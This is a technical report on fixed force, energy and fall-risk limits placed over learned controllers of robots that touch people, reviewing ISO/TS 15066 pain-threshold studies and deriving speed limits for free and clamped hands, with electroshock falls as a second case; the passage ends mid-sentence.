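# Fixed Force and Fall-Risk Limits for Learned Systems That Act on People's Bodies

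## How a fixed rule sits over a learned controller

A learned controller, also called a policy, is software that turns sensor readings into actions using a mapping fitted by training rather than written by an engineer. Developers train these controllers on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error, and use them to steer robot arms, humanoid robots and other machines that work close to people. Some of these machines can touch, push or knock down a person. A fixed rule is a limit or condition on the machine's behaviour that people write and training does not change. For example, it may cap a gripper's speed or forbid any action on a person standing at the top of a stair.

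A safety filter usually applies the rule. It is a second, much simpler component that sits between the controller and the motors (or the trigger). The controller reads its sensors and outputs a command, which the filter passes, alters or blocks. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for a robot arm that picks small objects out of a person's open palm. Every four milliseconds, the filter takes the speed output by the trained policy, computes the kinetic energy the gripper would have at that speed, and compares it with a fixed limit of 0.30 joules. With the 0.93 kg they assign to the moving end of the arm, the limit corresponds to about 0.8 metres per second. The filter leaves slower commands unchanged and scales faster ones down to that speed.

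Developers can also train a limit into the policy itself. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) describes a humanoid robot trained with a force threshold that changes every five seconds. The policy receives the current threshold as an input and so learns to stay gentle across a range of limits. How well the robot then stays within the threshold depends on how well the training worked, and a fixed rule is meant to remove that dependence.

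### An arm over a hand, a shock on a stair

This report uses two examples throughout. In one, a robot arm reaches across a workbench and its gripper hits a person's hand. The hand may be in the air, free to move with the blow, or flat on the table with the gripper coming down on it. The arm, speed and command are the same whether the hand is free or on the table.

In the other case, an electroshock weapon such as a TASER hits someone with a current that makes muscles contract and can take away control of posture. Here too, the device does the same thing whether the person falls onto grass or down a whole flight of stairs. Falls after such shocks have killed people.

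The two cases rest on different evidence. Tests of fixed rules over learned controllers come mostly from robotics, and many use obstacles or simulated scenes in place of people. For electroshock weapons, there are electrical limits and field records, but mostly from devices that a human officer aims and fires. These records help show what a shock and a fall do to a body, whether a person or a machine fires. They are a poor guide to how well a filter over a learned controller's decision to fire would work, because an officer can notice a staircase that nobody specified in advance, while a filter can respond only to what its sensors measure.

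### Force, energy and a hand that cannot move

Force is the strength of a push, measured in newtons. A one-kilogram bag of flour presses on a shelf with about 10 newtons. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. *GentleHumanoid* gives a pressure of 60 newtons per square centimetre for a 15-newton push through a square contact 0.5 centimetres on each side. Spread over 50 square centimetres, the same push produces 0.3 newtons per square centimetre.

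Kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is half the mass times the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. In a collision, the relevant mass is the effective mass, which is the mass a robot or body part presents along the direction of impact. It can differ greatly from the mass a scale would show. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) gives examples from ISO/TS 15066, the international technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The specification assigns the forearm 2 kg, although a typical male forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. It assigns the thigh 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person's leg is not free to recoil. A robot's effective mass also changes with its pose and the direction in which it strikes.

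Transient contact is a brief impact from which the body part can recoil, and the specification limits it to half a second. Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained pressing. In clamped contact, the body part is trapped, as with the hand on the table.

Zanella and colleagues model a 3 kg robot hitting a 1 kg body part at one metre per second, and treat the flesh between them as a spring. The robot has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. If the body part is free to move, it speeds up until both masses travel together at 0.75 metres per second, and only a quarter of the energy, about 0.38 joules, compresses the tissue. If the body part cannot move, all 1.5 joules go into the tissue. Force in a spring grows with the square root of the stored energy, so in this model trapping the body part doubles the peak force of the same impact.

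For a common research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, Zanella and colleagues put the average permissible speed before impact with a free hand at 2.209 metres per second. Where the hand might be clamped, the figure drops to 26% of that, or about 0.57. (Part of the drop comes from the stricter force limits that the specification sets for sustained pressing.)

These limits are based on pain onset, the force or pressure at which a person first reports pain, rather than on injury. Zanella and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that pain begins at a lower level than even mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should also avoid causing injury. Pain limits are also more practical because researchers can measure pain onset in volunteers. Most injury data come from post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which do not reliably show when minor harm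 begins in living people.

None of this applies directly to the electroshock weapon. A limit set at the onset of pain would rule the weapon out, so any workable limit has to concern injury, including injury from the fall. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) set out a general way to score contact loads against a limit, but they restrict it to blunt impact and sustained contact. They write that clamping, sharp tools and electrical hazards need further criteria.

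### Caps, conditions and fallbacks

The simplest rule sets a maximum for force, pressure, speed or energy, or, for the weapon, current and the length of the discharge. *ContactRL* uses a 0.30-joule budget. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to join industrial connectors while a deterministic layer limits the force along each axis. The limit is high while the arm moves through free space and drops as soon as it touches something. These limits are meant to protect hardware, but the same method could protect a hand. It is also worth capping how quickly force rises and the impulse, which is force added up over time. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) includes both limits.

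A cap alone applies the same limit to the free hand and the pinned hand. Distinguishing them requires a condition based on the facts about the person that change the harm: which body part is in the way, whether it can recoil, and how far the person could fall. For the arm, such a condition might be "if a hand rests on a surface below the gripper, use the clamped limit", and for the weapon, "no discharge at a person on a stair". Checking these conditions requires perception, which is often learned too. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter with a human-written geometric rule, but a trained image model has to find the obstacle before the rule can be applied.

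A prescribed fallback specifies what the machine does when no permitted command is available or a sensor fails. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the classical version, called Simplex. When a monitor detects that the learned controller is about to break a safety condition, control passes to a simple controller that engineers have already verified. Simplex intervenes more than a filter that rejects or adjusts single commands and leaves the learned controller in charge. A fallback can also be small. In the robot system described in *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), if the next movement would bring the gripper too close to an obstacle, the filter withholds the plan and commands a short retreat, upward and away.

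The right fallback, like the right cap, depends on the situation. If the fallback is to freeze in place, an arm may keep pressing on a hand pinned beneath it. The weapon can fall back to not firing or to cutting the current, but cutting the current doesn't help a person who has already begun to fall.

### Why not simply train the controller to be safe?

Developers do train models to act safely, which helps, but not enough. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of one vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The original broke a safety constraint in 71.1% of 900 simulated episodes. The version trained further on 19,664 safe demonstrations still did so in 52.6%, and its rate varied widely, from 4.7% in one group of 150 episodes to 80.7% in a harder group from the same set of tasks. Adding a geometric filter over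 the safety-trained version reduced the overall rate to 6.1%.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on a real arm that had to get past obstacles on a table. They trained some policies on varied routes to the goal and others on explicit avoidance. Without a filter, the varied-route policy avoided collision in 80% of runs and the avoidance policy in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, those figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, no run ended in a collision. The percentages are imprecise because they come from sets of 20 runs, but the filter clearly reduced collisions. The *ContactRL* policy was rewarded for gentle contact in training and broke its force limit in only 0.2% of simulated episodes, yet it still ran under an energy cap on the physical robot.

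A lack of data is part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that good recordings of failures and near misses in contact tasks are scarce, and a policy that learns by imitation has little to guide it in situations its demonstrations don't cover.

The other argument for a fixed rule is that people can check it separately from the learned controller. An engineer can confirm that a few lines of arithmetic never let through a speed above 0.8 metres per second, but nobody can read a trained network and confirm what it will do in every case. Mulkana and colleagues therefore call the correctness of their filter "provable independently of policy". They can prove that the filter enforces its energy cap of 0.30 joules, but they chose that budget empirically, so the proof doesn't show that the resulting force on a palm is tolerable.

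*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), sets out when a safety guarantee rests on the filter rather than the controller, so that a developer can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the safety argument. The controller must have no other route to the motors. Each set of commands that the filter certifies must, with high probability, contain no unsafe command, and the fallback needs its own safety case. Testing commands one at a time gives weaker protection if the controller can try again after each refusal. If a statistical check wrongly admits an unsafe command 5% of the time, the chance of admitting at least one is 40% after ten independent attempts and 92% after fifty. A plain arithmetic cap does not have this weakness, provided that the measurements it relies on are right.

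### What a fixed rule costs and what it misses

A fixed limit that applies in every situation must be set for the most dangerous one. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot arm unable to detect which body part it might hit, or whether that part could be trapped, must treat every contact as a clamped blow to the face and move no faster than about 0.10 metres per second. That is 5% of the speed allowed for contact with a free hand. Most industrial installations still use worst-case limits, partly because perception is not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer something simple and cheap.

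Filters can also reduce task success. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, one model trained only on ordinary demonstrations put a sponge into a basket in 30% of runs without a filter and 5% with it, because the corrections pushed the arm into positions that were absent from the training data. The filter did not reduce a second model's success on the sponge task, but cut its success at closing a drawer from 70% to 40%. Broader demonstrations raised success with the filter to between 65% and 90%, which suggests that much of the loss came from the training rather than the rule. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, the filter caused no measurable loss. The share of episodes that ended in success without a violation was 25.3% before and 25.6% after, though the policy already failed about three times in four and so had little performance to lose. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that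 a filter that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly or find no permissible command if the controller keeps proposing unsafe motion.

The more serious objection is that the rule leaves things out. *VLSA* (2025) presents a filter for vision-language-action models with "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees". Huang and colleagues built their own filter on the same design and saw no collisions. Wang and colleagues adapted that design to their own simulated tasks, where violations remained in 37.7% of episodes. They were testing a rival method, so the comparison calls for some caution, but their own filter also left violations in 6.1% of episodes. This kind of proof covers only the shapes, distances and motions that the filter works with, so it does not cover an object that the camera missed or an arm that moves differently from the filter's model of it.

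Better computation cannot always make up for a missing measurement. Wan and colleagues prove that if two situations produce the same sensor readings but call for different decisions, no filter can be both useful in one and safe in the other. Suppose an electroshock weapon's sensors return the same readings for a person on a lawn and a person at the top of a staircase. A filter that permits the discharge nine times in ten on the lawn will also permit it nine times in ten on the staircase. The remedy is a sensor that distinguishes the two places or a rule that forbids the discharge in both.

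## How much force a body tolerates, and how that is measured

Force limits for robots that share a workspace with people come mainly from tests in which volunteers let a machine press on them or hit them until it hurt. ISO/TS 15066 uses such results to set a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body. Zanella and colleagues trace its limits to an experiment at the University of Mainz and to earlier recommendations from German accident insurers on forces that carry a low risk of minor injury. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, keeps the limits unchanged, so they still depend heavily on the Mainz experiment, which ended in 2014.

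### Pressing until it hurts

The Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. They tested 29 points on the body in three rounds to find the lowest pressure that each person perceived as painful. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) paid for the work. Its summary, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, describes the instrument as an automatic algometer, which pushes a rod against the skin with steadily rising force while a film on the tip records the pressure. Vacuum mattresses kept the body part still, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body*.

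Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain how a volunteer ends the test. They used the same apparatus for later experiments at Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg. The volunteer holds a three-position switch, and the drive moves the rod forward while the switch is in the middle position. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pushes the switch further, which disconnects the drive, and the rod springs back.

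On the jaw muscle, the median volunteer at Mainz reported pain at 15 newtons, the most sensitive tenth at 9 or less, and the least sensitive tenth at 26 or more. On the pad of the index finger of the non-dominant hand, the corresponding figures were 58, 35 and 102 newtons. Most of this spread came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age had only a small effect.

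The specification sets its pressure limits at the third quartile of these results, so about three in four volunteers had already reported pain at the limit. For the jaw muscle, the limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), and the median pain threshold was 66. The limit would have had to be 34 for nine in ten of these volunteers to feel no pain there.

In 12,047 measurements, the researchers counted only 16 small bruises, in ten volunteers. All were on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and all occurred from the second round onward. DGUV concludes that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping in healthy people. But each volunteer stopped the machine at their own threshold, so the bruise count doesn't cover a sensitive person pressed up to the jaw limit, who would receive more than three times the pressure at which they would have stopped it.

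### One limit for edges and another for broad surfaces

The specification limits pressure to protect against narrow edges and force to protect against blunt surfaces, because an edge hurts at a lower force than a broad pad does. Behrens and Pliske attribute this difference to the spinal cord, which sums pain signals from the skin and passes them on only when the total crosses a threshold. A few strong signals from under an edge can cross it, and so can many weak ones from under a wide surface.

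The pressure limit p and the force limit F together determine the allowed force for a contact area A. The allowed force is p × A until that product reaches F, and it stays at F for larger areas. If a palm has limits of 70 N/cm² and 160 newtons and the pressure is even, the pressure limit applies up to about 2.3 cm² and the force limit applies beyond that. Since real pressure is uneven and nobody knows exactly where the force limit takes over, a tester has to check both. Zanella and colleagues suggest raising the allowed force in proportion to the contact area when that area is known to be larger than the small area assumed in the specification's tables. Under these limits, that works only until the allowed force reaches F.

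The table compares the specification's pressure limits for slow pressing with the limits that Behrens and Pliske recommend based on tests on about 110 volunteers between 2015 and 2019. They also used the third quartile. The force values come only from Behrens and Pliske.

| Body point | ISO/TS 15066: slow pressure (N/cm²) | Behrens and Pliske: slow pressure (N/cm²) | Same: impact pressure (N/cm²) | Same: slow force (N) | Same: impact force (N) |
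|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 170 | 100 | 130 |
| Temple | 110 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Palm, non-dominant | 260 | 70 | 290 | 160 | 360 |
| Back of hand, non-dominant | 190 | 180 | 470 | 140 | 250 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 160 | 160 | 220 |

For a hand lying palm down under a gripper, the specification allows a pressure of 190 N/cm², close to the 180 N/cm² that Behrens and Pliske allow. For a hand lying palm up, the specification allows 260 N/cm², but Behrens and Pliske allow only 70 N/cm².

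Behrens and Pliske's slow-pressing pressures come from repeating the Mainz test with eleven people to check its results. The median forces were fairly close to those from Mainz, at 14 newtons against 15 for the jaw muscle and 47 against 58 for the finger pad. The pressures were much lower, at 26 N/cm² against 66 for the jaw and 53 against 185 for the finger pad. If people begin to hurt at about the same force under the same small block, the peak pressures should also be similar, so the gap probably comes from how the two teams recorded or processed the pressure rather than from the volunteers. At Fraunhofer, the film did not cover the whole face of the block, so the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. Behrens and Pliske write that they do not believe the Mainz pressures represent actual pain thresholds, and they strongly recommend their own for future standards.

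Eleven people is a small sample for replacing a study of 100, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 15 points of the body in 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50. Although the title refers to collisions, the tests used slow pressing, at one millimetre per second. The third quartile of the results is below the specification's limit at every point except the back of the hand. At the thigh it is 94 N/cm² against a limit of 250, and at the palm 119 against 260. The difference is more striking because the volunteers were all men, who had higher thresholds than women in the Mainz study. On this evidence, the specification's pressure limits are too high for several soft parts of the body, if they are meant to match its stated threshold.

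### Why a brief blow gets twice the allowance

The specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second as for slow pressing. People can take more force before it hurts if the force comes and goes quickly, as experiments in the 1990s had indicated.

Behrens and Pliske tested this with a pendulum. They swung a weight of about 6 or 16 kg into a volunteer's body, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Straps and cushions held the body part being tested in place. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before the blow. Since the pain threshold lay between the last painless blow and the first painful one, the researchers used the midpoint as their estimate.

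Impact thresholds were higher than slow-pressing thresholds at every point tested, but the recommended force limit for impact was at least twice the limit for slow pressing at only 11 of the 28 points. The ratio between the limits is 1.8 to 2.8 on the hand and fingers, so doubling the slow-pressing limit is about right for a robot that might hit a free hand. The ratio is only 1.2 on the breastbone, 1.3 on the abdomen and 1.4 on the thigh. Doubling the measured slow-pressing limit for the breastbone would allow 180 newtons, but the limit from the impact tests is 110. Some of the variation may come from differences between volunteers, because at most points different groups took the pressing and impact tests.

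The comparison is cleaner for the head, because the same twenty people took both tests with the blunt probe. The ratios are 1.3 at the forehead, 1.1 at the temple and 1.4 at the jaw muscle, which are good grounds for giving the skull and face no increase. Pain in the skin of the forehead is also a poor measure of how far a blow jolts the brain, so even a correct pain ratio would not establish what is safe there. The physicians who advised the project ruled out tests on the neck muscle because pressure on the nerves beneath it could make a volunteer briefly lose consciousness and fall, so the neck limits are estimates scaled from the jaw muscle.

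For pressure, doubling makes the earlier disagreement worse. Twice the specification's slow limit for the abdomen is 280 N/cm², while the pendulum tests support about 50. For the back of the non-dominant hand, doubling gives 380, which is below the measured 470. If both the specification's slow limits and the Fraunhofer impact results were right, the body would tolerate less pressure in a brief blow than in a slow squeeze at 18 of the 28 points. That contradicts the force measurements from the same project and is another reason to doubt the Mainz pressures.

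Peak pressure in an impact is hard to measure, so the force ratios are more reliable evidence. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) also tried a pressure film but discarded the data, because the film did not cover the whole contact area and was probably too slow to record the peak.

### Collisions with people who can move

Strapping the body part in place makes a test repeatable, but a worker hit by a robot arm is usually free to move. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds* describes pendulum tests on 37 men aged 19 to 32 whose limbs could recoil. The researchers struck the outer upper arm of seated volunteers and the thigh of standing ones. They used two aluminium impactors of equal weight, a wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm. Impact speeds started at 0.8 metres per second and rose in steps to at most 2 metres per second.

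The sharper shape typically caused pain at a lower force, and the researchers doubt that a single force limit per body part can cover robots of different shapes. The force peaked after 29 to 41 milliseconds on average, depending on the body part and the impactor. The specification's definition of a brief contact includes contacts of up to 500 milliseconds, more than ten times as long. The doubled limit therefore applies to a shove that builds up over 300 or 400 milliseconds, though such a shove is unlike these blows and not quite like the slow pressing at Mainz.

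*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) reports tests at 29 body parts in 40 men, who indicated when pain began and when they could bear no more. Depending on the body part, average onset ranged from 24 to 107 newtons, and the bearable maximum from 90 to 430 newtons. In terms of pressure, onset ranged from 22 to 113 N/cm² and the bearable maximum from 100 to 529 N/cm². For both force and pressure, the low and high ends of the range for the bearable maximum are about four times those for onset, or slightly more.

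The onset figures also depend on the instructions volunteers receive. Behrens and Pliske told volunteers to stop at slight pain. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale and explained it as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Their highest average was 196 N/cm², at the back of the hand, compared with 113 N/cm² in the 2022 tests. Part of that gap may come from the different instructions rather than from physical differences between the volunteers' hands.

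In the newest experiment, published in July 2026 as *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed contact bodies of three sizes (the two smaller ones 7 and 14 mm square) against human subjects to separate pain in the skin from pain in deeper tissue. They want to build a dummy that detects when contact would hurt a person, so that companies could routinely test their robots against the limits without volunteers.

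### Pain limits and injury limits

Post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions each miss minor harm for a different reason. Specimens show fractures well, but they cannot be used to measure pain and do not bruise as living bodies do. Dummies have no tissue to injure, so their readings can be interpreted only with injury data from other sources. Reconstructions cover only accidents serious enough to have been recorded.

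Zanella and colleagues describe car safety research that defines injury limits by the energy a body can absorb before irreversible damage. Several robotics researchers used this approach before ISO/TS 15066 appeared. A robot kept just within such a limit could still bruise a worker every day.

Park and colleagues attribute the lack of accurate data on the mildest injuries partly to the ethics of injuring volunteers. Some researchers have come close to collecting such data. Design World reported that Fraunhofer's volunteer collision tests would stop at the first swelling or bruising, or when a subject reached the pain threshold. Other researchers hit pig skin instead, and the 2024 team took its top speed of 2 metres per second from a study of skin injury in minipigs.

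The pain experiments give the best support for treating pain as the more cautious basis, because the researchers also looked for damage. Park and colleagues took 4,050 photographs of skin immediately after pressing. The most common marks were dents (43.8%) and redness (30.8%), and there were also four scratches. Most marks faded within minutes or hours, and nobody reported any the next day. In the 2024 impact tests, a dermatologist helped check the skin and confirmed redness in two cases, both from the wedge on the thigh, with no bruising. These results and the 16 bruises at Mainz suggest that in healthy adults pain nearly always comes before injury.

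Setting the limit at the third quartile reduces that margin somewhat. For the most sensitive tenth of people tested at Mainz, the jaw limit is at least three times their own pain onset. The fourfold gap between onset and maximum bearable pain suggests that most of them could bear it. The tests cannot show whether it would bruise them, because each test stopped when the volunteer first felt pain.

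### People unlike the volunteers

All of these experiments excluded people who might be easier to hurt. Fraunhofer took only people of working age, and its physicians rejected anyone with a condition that might cause complications. Park and colleagues excluded men with pacemakers, artificial metal joints or chronic illness. The 2024 study excluded people with diabetes, abnormal sensation, or disorders of the nerves, muscles or bones. These precautions were sensible, but because of them the limits lack direct evidence for the people a robot is likely to meet in a hospital or a home. DGUV says the Mainz results cannot readily be transferred to sick people.

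Extrapolating pain thresholds by age could set force limits too high for older people. In Park and colleagues' sample, men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every point, by up to 32%. Extending that trend would give a man of 80 a higher limit than a man of 25. However, a pain threshold measures when a load starts to hurt, and it can rise without the skin or bone becoming any stronger. If an older person feels pain later, they have less warning before an injury.

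The extreme case is someone with reduced sensation, such as a person with nerve damage in the hand, who may feel nothing as a gripper closes on it. A fixed limit taken from healthy volunteers still bounds the force on that hand, which is an advantage over relying on the person to cry out or pull away. Limits set specifically for people with nerve damage have to be based on evidence about injury rather than on their own pain thresholds, because nerve damage raises those thresholds without making the tissue harder to injure.

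Fragile bones may break under less force while pain still starts at the same force, which would narrow the gap between pain and fracture. The volunteer tests cannot show how much of that gap remains, because they stopped at pain and the volunteers had sound bones. They also included no children. Pagliarani and colleagues write that acceptable limits depend on the user, and that a robot working near a premature infant's head or airway, for example, would need evidence specific to that vulnerability. Outside the factory, the adult limits are at best an upper bound, and a developer who expects frail users or children needs a lower figure and a reason for it.

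The experiments were also set up to prevent falls. In the 2024 thigh tests, the standing volunteers held on to a support. At Fraunhofer, straps and cushions held the body part in place. This was necessary to measure the contact safely, but the resulting limits cover only the contact. The 220 newtons that Behrens and Pliske recommend for an impact on the thigh is about the weight of a 22 kg load. A healthy adult with a handhold can take that without much pain, but the same push could topple a frail person, or someone at the top of a stair, without exceeding any limit in the table.

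## Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A robot's controller commands motion, and the robot exerts force on a person only after contact, when there may be no time to react. In the model that ISO/TS 15066 uses, the force from a typical research arm hitting a free hand peaks about four milliseconds after first contact, which is one cycle of the filter that Mulkana and colleagues placed over their learned policy. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a speed limit that the robot obeys before it touches anyone.

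### Two masses and a spring

The model treats the robot as a single mass, m_R, moving in a straight line, and the body part as a second mass, m_H, at rest. It treats the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k, which is 75 newtons per millimetre for the face and the hands. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from the moment when the spring is most compressed.

The robot makes contact at speed v. Compression, and with it force, is greatest when both masses move at the same speed, u. Momentum doesn't change during the collision, so

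m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × u

and u = m_R × v / (m_R + m_H).

The robot arrived with a kinetic energy of ½ × m_R × v². At greatest compression, the two masses together have ½ × (m_R + m_H) × u², which is less. The difference, E, has gone into the tissue. Substituting for u gives

E = ½ × m × v², where m = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Physicists call m the reduced mass. It is smaller than either of the two masses, and if one is much lighter than the other, m is close to the lighter one.

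A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² / (2k). Setting this equal to E, with F at its limit F_max, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(k × m)

The permitted speed doubles if the force limit doubles, and halves if the tissue is four times as stiff. This speed is relative to the body part, so if the limit is 1.4 metres per second and a worker reaches towards the gripper at 1 metre per second, the robot may move towards the worker at only 0.4 metres per second.

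A hand flat on a table cannot speed up, so in the model it has infinite mass, and the reduced mass m equals m_R.

ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) object in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* that this assumption is highly conservative. Zanella and colleagues reply that the assumption does not affect the limit, because any bounce comes after the peak force. They are right about the peak force, since the derivation above depends only on what happens up to that moment.

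Bounce does affect how fast the body part moves after the collision. A free hand hit by a 5.5 kg robot is moving at 90% of the robot's original speed by the moment of greatest compression. If the collision is perfectly elastic, the hand leaves at 1.8 times the robot's original speed, perhaps into the edge of a shelf. The formula sets no limit on that second impact, or on a stumble that follows a push.

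### Speed limits for a face and a hand

Zanella and colleagues use the specification's method to calculate a robot mass of 5.545 kg for the Franka Emika Panda with nothing attached. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the body constants: 65 newtons and 4.4 kg for the face, 140 newtons and 0.6 kg for the hand, and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for both. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the same forces and stiffnesses. For a brief contact, the hand's limit doubles to 280 newtons, while the face's limit stays at 65 newtons.

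For a free face, m is 5.545 × 4.4 / 9.945, or 2.45 kg. With k at 75,000 newtons per metre, √(k × m) is about 429, so the speed limit is 65 / 429, or 0.15 metres per second. The other cases work the same way.

| Contact | Force limit (N) | Reduced mass (kg) | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, free to move | 65 | 2.45 | 0.15 |
| Face, against a wall | 65 | 5.545 | 0.10 |
| Hand, free to move | 280 | 0.54 | 1.39 |
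| Hand, flat on a table | 140 | 5.545 | 0.22 |

Putting the hand on the table cuts the permitted speed to less than a sixth. The force limit halves, which halves the speed, and the larger reduced mass cuts the speed by a further factor of 3.2. The arm's permitted kinetic energy falls about forty-fold, from 5.4 joules when it moves towards a free hand to 0.13 joules when it moves towards a hand on the table.

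Some researchers, including Benzi and colleagues, cap the robot's entire kinetic energy at the amount the tissue can store. Zanella and colleagues point out that this cap treats every body part as clamped. For a hand that is free to move, the cap would reduce the speed limit from 1.39 to 0.43 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues publish higher speeds for the hand. With the same robot mass of 5.545 kg, their results come to about 1.99 metres per second for a free hand and 0.31 for a clamped one. By the formula, those speeds correspond to forces of 400 and 200 newtons rather than 280 and 140. Zanella and colleagues appear to have used a pressure limit of 200 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), which the specification sets for the ball of the thumb and the back of the dominant hand, over a contact area of 1 cm². This gives 200 newtons for a clamped hand and, when doubled, 400 for a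 free one.

Most of the paper's other results match the specification's force limits, so the hand seems to be an exception. DGUV counts a contact as failed if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. On 1 cm² of hand, the force limit of 140 newtons is lower, so it should apply. The paper's average speeds for the hand, quoted earlier, should therefore fall by 30%, from 2.209 to about 1.55 metres per second when the hand is free and from 0.57 to about 0.40 when it is clamped.

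### Disagreement over the trapped hand

The figure of 0.22 metres per second assumes an immovable hand. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification's own method lowers the force limit for slow or clamped contact but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, as if the hand could still recoil. This gives a speed limit of 0.69 metres per second. At that speed, the force on a trapped hand would be about 450 newtons, more than three times the force limit.

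The error is small for heavy body parts. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg, so treating it as immovable lowers the permitted speed by only about 6%. But the error is large for the hands and lower arms, and DGUV writes that clamping of these parts determines the design in most applications.

A physical test should catch the mistake. DGUV tells testers to fix the measuring device in place, so it cannot recoil either. Testers compare the first peak in force with the brief limit and any remaining force with the slow limit. An arm moving at 0.69 metres per second would exceed even the brief limit of 280 newtons.

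To get repeatable results, testers also fix the device in place when they check impacts on a free body part. The formula gives a force of about 900 newtons on a fixed device at the free-hand speed of 1.39 metres per second. The arm would have to slow to 0.43 metres per second to pass, so a company that planned around the calculated speed would probably have to slow its robot after testing.

The specification's wording causes further disagreement. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification first distinguishes transient from quasi-static contact by whether the body part can recoil, and later adds a second criterion, how long the force lasts. Almost all collaborative robots now stop or back away when they detect a collision, so a hand on a table may be unable to recoil but feel the force for only a fraction of a second. Such contact fits neither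 of the later definitions. A white paper from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA treats contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards.

Kirschner and colleagues calculated the speeds that different interpretations of the specification would allow when a Franka arm hits a trapped hand. Using the brief force limit and the specification's hand mass of 0.6 kg gives 1.29 metres per second. Using the same limit but treating the hand as immovable gives 0.40 metres per second. Under two other interpretations, engineers skip the formula, measure the force and compare it with either the slow limit or the brief one.

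They then tried the calculated speeds on four commercial arms, using a measuring device with a spring in place of flesh. They did not test 1.29 metres per second because they expected more than 500 newtons, the most the device could take. At the speeds calculated for an immovable hand, the arms produced between 228 and 427 newtons, and five of the eight readings exceeded the 280-newton limit. (The speeds in their table correspond to about 260 newtons in the formula, so speeds based on the full 280 would probably have produced slightly more force.)

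Since the device contained a spring, the properties of living tissue cannot explain these errors. The formula treats the robot as a coasting mass, but a real arm's motors are still driving it when it hits. Kirschner and colleagues write that an accurate model would need to include how sensitively the robot detects contact and how far it travels before stopping, both of which vary with its posture. At the same speed, the Franka produced 289 newtons with the contact point about 50 centimetres from its base and 228 newtons at about 70 centimetres.

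They recommend abandoning the formula for impacts on trapped body parts and instead mapping each robot's measured forces at different speeds and positions. An engineer could use the map to choose a starting speed for testing. Without one, finding a safe speed took them about 50 minutes for one contact point and one body part. They estimate that three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and the engineer has to repeat the work whenever the installation changes.

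They also report that the formula usually overestimates the force on a person's back by more than 100 newtons. That finding is doubtful. At the 0.63 metres per second they list for the Franka, the formula predicts about 260 newtons, and they measured 237 and 300. They got the overestimate by comparing those readings with the 420-newton limit, which the formula would predict only at a much higher speed.

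The pendulum tests by Behrens and Pliske help determine which limit suits a trapped hand, because the volunteers' hands could not recoil. For a hand that cannot move, their impact limit of 250 newtons for the back of the non-dominant hand gives a speed limit of 0.39 metres per second. This is a reasonable basis for the initial impact if the arm reliably backs off afterwards. The lower speed of 0.22 metres per second keeps even the first peak below the slow limit, which leaves a margin for errors like those Kirschner and colleagues measured.

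### How heavy the robot is

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts, regardless of the arm's posture or direction of movement.

A more exact method considers how strongly the arm resists a push at the point of contact. If a given force in one direction makes that point accelerate only a little, the effective mass in that direction is large. For a nearly straight arm pushed along its length, it can be very large. The calculation is

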